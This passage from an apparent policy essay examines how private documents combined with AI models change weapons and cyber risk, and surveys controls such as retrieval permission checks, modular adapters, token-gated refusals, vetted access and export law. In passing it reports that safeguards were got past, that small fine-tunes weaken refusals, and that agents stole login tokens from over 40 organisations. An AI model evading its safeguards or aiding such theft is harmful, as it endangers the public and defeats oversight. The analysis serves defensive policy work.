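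These judgements deserve some weight because the company can test its models without safeguards, which outsiders usually cannot do. But the company is judging its own product, and the threshold it uses can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR also notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on tests with human participants, which are slow to repeat for each release.

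A judgement about a model also does not automatically apply to the same model connected to unpublished records. If a model falls short of CB-2 because it lacks rare expertise, a laboratory's private notes may supply some of it, since part of that expertise is knowing which approaches have already failed. A model just below the threshold might therefore cross it with the right corpus. This possibility follows from what the threshold measures, though no public result shows that it has happened.

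### The missing experiment

Almost no trials have isolated the effect of retrieval from non-public data or fine-tuning on it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss with extra training and browsing measured the model's answers, not what a person could do with them. To measure the effect on people, researchers would need at least four groups: one with neither the non-public documents nor a model, one with only the documents, one with only the model, and one with both.

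Suppose researchers asked novices to diagnose a fault in a P-7 and got these invented results:

| | No model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| No private reports | 5% | 10% |
| With private reports | 30% | 50% |

An employee who already has the reports gains 20 percentage points from the model. An outsider who already has a public model gains 40 points by reaching Tarnwick's assistant. The two figures answer different questions, and neither is available from a trial that compares a model with web search. The table also shows whether documents and models strengthen each other:

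interaction = P(both) − P(reports alone) − P(model alone) + P(neither)

The interaction here is 50 − 30 − 10 + 5, or 15 points. A positive interaction means that the reports and the model together help more than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the replies about selection, explanation and troubleshooting are right. An interaction near zero would mean that the reports help just as much without a model. To test fine-tuning, researchers would add a group whose model was trained on the reports.

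The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits the top row of this table. The virology task in which Zhang and colleagues handed out a paper roughly fits the bottom row, except that the paper was public and the models did not receive it.

Running all four groups in a laboratory would be expensive. If 6.6% of one group succeeded, as in the internet group, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, and METR reports that four people worked on it for over a year. Most of those costs were fixed, so a larger trial would not cost proportionally more. The main obstacle is finding skilled staff. Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Researchers could avoid hazardous material by using a company's unpublished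 repair records or a harmless laboratory's notes. Such a trial would at least show how much private documents and models add to each other's usefulness in general.

### Nuclear, chemical and cyber harm

The second premise probably fails most often for nuclear weapons. Producing enriched uranium or plutonium takes large industrial plants, and governments guard existing stocks closely. Somebody without the material gains almost nothing from a disclosed design detail. A state that has the material but little test data could gain much more, but the detail it lacks is likely to be classified and therefore absent from public corpora.

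Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. Some of the ingredients have industrial uses, but governments control trade in important ones, and making and handling the product takes equipment and practice. A company's private production records could help with problems that journals rarely cover, such as a process that works in a flask but not in a factory. No public trial seems to have measured what people can do with a model's help in either field, so these comparisons rest on general features of the weapons.

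*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts' top concern was biology that could start a pandemic, not chemical attacks. These results reflect informed worry, though, and most respondents presumably have no more trial data than anyone else.

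The third premise is much easier to satisfy in cybersecurity, because attacks take place on computers and an agent that can describe a step can often carry it out. Anthropic reports that lone operators attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These observations come from a provider's investigations and have no control group, but they involve completed attacks, whereas the biology cases involve plans and paperwork.

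Non-public data is also more directly dangerous here, because a working password takes no further skill to use, whereas a biologist who obtains a private protocol still has to make it work. The same investigation describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its operators already had the documents, so if the objection held, a model would have helped them little. But few people could read that much text quickly enough to use it, so selecting the relevant material may account for most of the uplift.

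## Controls on documents, training and model access

Someone who has stolen a document can use it with any model, so controls on non-public data work best before the data leaves its owner. After that, the remaining controls depend on who holds the documents, who holds the model weights and who runs the model.

### Who can still intervene

The table covers an organisation, here Tarnwick Water, that adds its own documents to a model made by another company.

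| Case | Who controls the documents | Who controls training | Who can filter outputs | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, retrieval | Tarnwick | The provider | Tarnwick and the provider | Tarnwick can close the document store, and the provider can end the service |
| Closed model, fine-tuning | Tarnwick, but deleting them leaves the facts in the weights | The provider, using Tarnwick's data | Tarnwick and the provider | The provider can delete the fine-tuned model |
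| Open-weight model, retrieval | Tarnwick | Anyone with a copy of the model | Whoever runs the copy | Tarnwick can close the store, but nobody can recall the base model |
| Open-weight model, fine-tuning | Tarnwick, but deleting them leaves the facts in the weights | Anyone with a copy of the model | Whoever runs the copy | Tarnwick, until somebody publishes or steals the fine-tuned weights |

Tarnwick can use an open-weight base model without making its data public. If the company runs the model on its own server, it controls every document, answer and login, and no provider receives the reports. That may protect the reports better than a closed model would. The danger comes when fine-tuned weights leave the server. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that policy should stop treating "open" and "closed" as the only two options. The table shows one reason to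 do so, which is that two systems built on the same open-weight model can leave their owners with very different amounts of control.

### Permission checks before retrieval

The operator of a document store can tag each chunk with the groups allowed to read it. When someone asks a question, the software looks up their groups and searches only the chunks those groups can read. If a contractor asks at what pressure the P-7's casing cracks, the search can return the public data sheet but not the failure report. The model may then wrongly answer "25 bar", but it cannot disclose the 38 bar given in the failure report.

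The software should check access before it searches. If it instead searches everything, keeps the best five chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, the contractor gets only one chunk when four of the five are private, and a permitted chunk in sixth place never reaches the model. The contractor could also infer from the short list that Tarnwick has private reports on the subject. BM25 scores can reveal similar information even when the check comes first, because the weight BM25 gives a word depends on how many chunks contain it. If the software counts restricted chunks too, someone who can see the scores could work out that "P-7" is common in files they cannot open. Hiding the scores or keeping separate counts for each group solves this.

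An agent often runs under an account that can open every file, so the software has to apply the user's permissions to each search and each file the agent opens. Summaries and saved conversations need the same restrictions as the documents they draw on. Otherwise, a contractor could read a restricted figure such as "38 bar" in an engineer's old chat.

Permission checks work with both open-weight and closed models, as long as the user does not control the server. They cannot stop an authorised engineer from passing on the answer, or protect a secret that someone could piece together from individually harmless files.

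### A separate module for each group of readers

Ordinary fine-tuning mixes the training documents into the same weights, so a permission check cannot separate them afterwards. Modular designs confine each document collection to its own part of the network, and the operator can switch that part off.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organisations to improve a shared model without sharing their data. Each owner starts with the same public model of 7 billion weights and makes a second copy of some of its layers, called an expert. The owner trains only this copy and a small vector that describes the expert's subject. The owners then pool their experts, and a router uses the vectors to decide which experts process each token.

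A model with seven such experts averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. The removal is complete because no other part of the model trained on that owner's data.

An expert that stays in the model can still leak its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and let it try ten times to continue each one. It reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the documents. The mathematics expert had gone through its data only three times. The same attack recovered 60% of the documents from a model they had deliberately trained for 100 passes on a small dataset. Tarnwick's case would be closer to the 100-pass model, since a model needs a great deal of repetition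 to learn a small corpus. The test also looked only for exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase that disclosed a secret such as "38 bar".

FlexOlmo is also far too large for a water company, since each of its experts was trained on 50 billion tokens and Tarnwick has only about 200,000 tokens of text. A LoRA adapter, which is a correction added to a frozen model, gives the same separation with less compute. Only the maintenance adapter would contain the figure, and the server would load that adapter only for engineers.

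A person who belongs to several groups may need several adapters at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that performance generally fell when they switched on more than one. Their method, GRAM, builds separate modules into the model during pretraining. In the main experiment, they trained a model with 800 million weights on a large body of general text and four smaller collections, each with its own module. The collections covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time, and the other three modules were switched off.

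The operator can then switch on any combination of modules. Four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run, and ten would cover all 1,023 combinations of an agency's ten compartments. The researchers measured how well each version predicted a subject with

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject equally well / training the ordinary model received

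A ratio of 1 means the version does as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on. It scored 0.61 on one topic whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a separate model that had never trained on that topic. Both scores are well above zero because predicting a story on any topic depends largely on knowing ordinary English. In the main experiment, GRAM matched separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute.

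GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels, which matters for an organisation with disorganised files. When only half the text had a subject label, its ratio on the subjects it was supposed to lack was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those methods treated unlabelled virology as general text, so every user's version of the model learned it.

GRAM is less suitable for protecting single secrets. Restricted text also changes the shared weights half the time, so a detail such as "38 bar" could end up in the part of the model that every user gets. An average result across a whole subject would not reveal this leak. Training an adapter on a frozen model prevents it. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only up to 5 billion weights, and they do not know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million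 tokens, and they expect a larger one to recover some of the missing ability.

With any of these designs, a developer can publish the shared part of the model and keep the sensitive modules on its own server. If a sensitive module is made public, anyone can switch it on.

### Marking text so that only the provider can unlock it

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes Token Inoculation, a method that leaves hazardous knowledge in the model's weights but ties it to a secret token. During continued pretraining, software places the token before each sentence it scores as hazardous. Fine-tuning then trains the model to refuse every hazardous question unless the token appears just before the answer, in which case it gives the real answer. The provider's software never adds the token for the public, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

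The aim is to avoid refusing harmless questions in the same field. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions.

| Version | WMDP biology, correct | General and biology questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Ordinary refusal training made the model decline 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, while Token Inoculation made it decline only 33. The advantage was less convincing on some other models. Llama 3.1 8B still got 30.2% of the WMDP questions right, and its score on the general questions fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

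Users could not get the answers by typing the token into a question. This made refusals slightly more common, probably because in training the token came before the answer rather than in the question.

Lee and colleagues also found that models refused more selectively when they retained more of the hazardous knowledge. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that a model with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions more cleanly, but the two tasks differ. Rathi and Radford wanted their model to refuse a whole subject, which only requires it to tell the familiar from the unfamiliar. With Token Inoculation, a model has to tell hazardous virology from harmless virology, and it plausibly needs to know both to do that.

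If Tarnwick used this method, its server would add the token for engineers and leave it out for contractors. The same weights would serve both groups and would contain "38 bar", so the company would be relying on the model to refuse contractors. Without the token, the Qwen model still answered 5.3% of the hazardous questions correctly when they had no answer options. The method also needs closed weights, because someone with a copy of the model could insert the token or fine-tune the refusals away. Lee and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model.

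### A filtered model with a restricted database

Another design filters hazardous text out of the training data and puts it in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. A student who asks about a dangerous virus gets an answer from the filtered model alone, while an approved vaccine researcher gets one based on the restricted papers. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggest that retrieval would work for simple questions, since their filtered models could use a passage they were given. For harder questions, a GRAM-style module could supply the background that the filter removed, but this would put some of the knowledge back into weights.

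Public models have not been trained on Tarnwick's reports, so the first half of this design is already in place. Tarnwick only has to add a permission check on the document store.

The base model can be open-weight here, as long as the database stays on a controlled server. But users can supply their own documents, so if the restricted papers are also in university libraries, anyone can put them in the context of a downloaded model, and controlling the database protects very little. The design gives much better protection to text that exists nowhere else.

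### Access for vetted users

Providers of closed models can give different users different safeguards without changing the weights. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick for getting past them is more likely to unlock something harmless than something dangerous. Vetted defenders can avoid these false alarms by using Mythos.

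The process for choosing trusted users can be opaque. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was not public and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. A small laboratory with a good reason to use the model had no way to request access. Approving whole organisations also carries a risk, because a large one might have thousands of employees, any of whom could misuse the model.

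Vetting also checks the account holder, who may not be the person asking the questions. The resellers and covert platforms that Anthropic found in its biology investigations show how access can pass to others. Tarnwick would face this on a small scale if an engineer lent a contractor a password. Logs and a limit on the number of questions would help the company notice and contain the leak, but it could do neither once somebody had the model's weights.

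### Controlling new data at the source

A government or funder could also restrict data before any developer has it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
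| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that enhance such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take out only results that had been checked. They could train a model there, but nobody could take out its weights if the data were highly hazardous. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

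The proposal also includes tools from computer security that would suit a company. Tarnwick could plant a decoy report of an imaginary pump, the P-7X, cracking at 41.3 bar. If an outside model gave that figure, the company would have good evidence that its files had leaked.

One objection to requiring permission to use data is that it slows research. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposal would therefore guarantee response times, allow appeals to an independent body and lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a major outbreak. Their main answer to the objection is that the vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0.

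That reply is only partly convincing. A small share of all data can include most of what a virologist needs, and level 1 covers new genetic sequences from a very wide range of viruses. Badly aimed rules can also do harm. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that existing rules against bioweapons proliferation may be raising the risk. The case for the top two levels is much stronger, because they cover less data and the data are expensive to produce.

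The levels would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public. Their usefulness also depends on models needing laboratory measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, controls on new measurements will achieve less.

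### European rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes this threshold as a rule of thumb, while the Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed it.

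If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Tarnwick would come nowhere near either. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 28 million tokens of rewritten reports takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.8 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸

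calculations, and the lower threshold is about 25,000 times as high. Han and colleagues' largest experiment, including the generation of its training text, would fall short by a factor of about 250.

Retrieval uses no training compute and does not change the weights, so by this test it cannot make Tarnwick the provider of a new model. This inference covers only the duties for general-purpose models. The Act also regulates AI systems, meaning complete applications, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that people who modify a system can also become providers. Tarnwick could have a system provider's duties for a retrieval assistant, depending on how the assistant is used.

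The compute threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to disclosure risk. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can badly weaken a model's refusals, and training on a few million tokens can teach it a company's secrets. Nearly all risky modifications would go undetected if the threshold were used to find them, because they use too little compute to reach it.

### US export controls and open weights

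US export rules cover "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use controlled goods. Sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Until 2026 these rules affected AI mostly through chips. A Biden administration rule created a control category for the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

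On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and have it find software flaws. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same flaws. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers return to Mythos on June 26. Commerce dropped the licence requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

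Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis plausible and separated three things the government might control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But a closed model's weights never reach its users.
- Individual answers might count as technology if they help someone develop or use a controlled item.
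- Remote use of the model is the most doubtful. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical that access to a model counts as a deemed export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a user who sends a question and gets a reply never sees the weights. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat handing over the finished program as a deemed export. The essay's reading of the existing rules seems the better one, but the withdrawal of the order did not settle the question.

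The timing of controls matters more for open-weight models, because a licence requirement cannot retrieve copies that are already public. The rules also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, which probably covers published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right points. A government could try to block a release in advance, but that might raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

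Export rules can also apply to a company's own documents. If the P-7 were a controlled product, emailing its failure report to an engineer abroad could require a licence. An assistant that told the engineer "38 bar" would pass on a technical fact from that report, and there seems to be little reason for the law to distinguish between a figure retrieved from a document store and one produced from fine-tuned weights.

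### Restricted nuclear data

The US Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject. The category covers information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, and using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Restricted Data is often called "born classified" because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it, whereas other secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them.

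The content of an answer therefore matters more than its origin. A retrieval system that returned a restricted page would disclose Restricted Data, and so would a fine-tuned model that stated the same facts from its weights. In principle, a model that worked out a restricted detail from public physics papers might also disclose Restricted Data.

It is unclear how far the government could enforce that last claim. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the writer had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government won a temporary order, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court ruled on whether the law can restrict information that private people derive themselves, and a model's inferences would raise the same question.

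### Whether weights inherit the status of their data

No general rule restricts model weights because they were trained on restricted data. The clearest rule for a particular kind of data comes from NIH, which in a 2025 notice told researchers with access to its controlled human genomic data not to share generative models trained on those data, or keep those models after the approved project ends, because they can reveal their training data. In effect, the restrictions on the data also apply to the weights. The proposal for pathogen data would do much the same for models trained on highly hazardous data.

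The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If Tarnwick published model weights that readily produced "38 bar", it would probably lose that protection, however it had labelled the file.

Applying a document's restrictions to every model trained on it can go too far as a general rule. A model may train on trillions of tokens and retain nothing recognisable from most documents. Under such a rule, a single misplaced page could make a harmless model unlawful to share. The rule would also give owners less reason to use protections such as differential privacy.

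Fine-tuning on a small private corpus is meant to make the model remember the documents, and failing to extract a particular fact in testing cannot prove that the model doesn't contain it. It makes sense to treat the resulting weights as being as sensitive as the most sensitive document in the corpus, unless the owner has strong evidence that the facts cannot be extracted.

Modular designs make that rule easier to follow. If Tarnwick trains a maintenance adapter on a frozen public model, only the adapter needs the same protection as the failure report, and the company can share or replace the base model freely.
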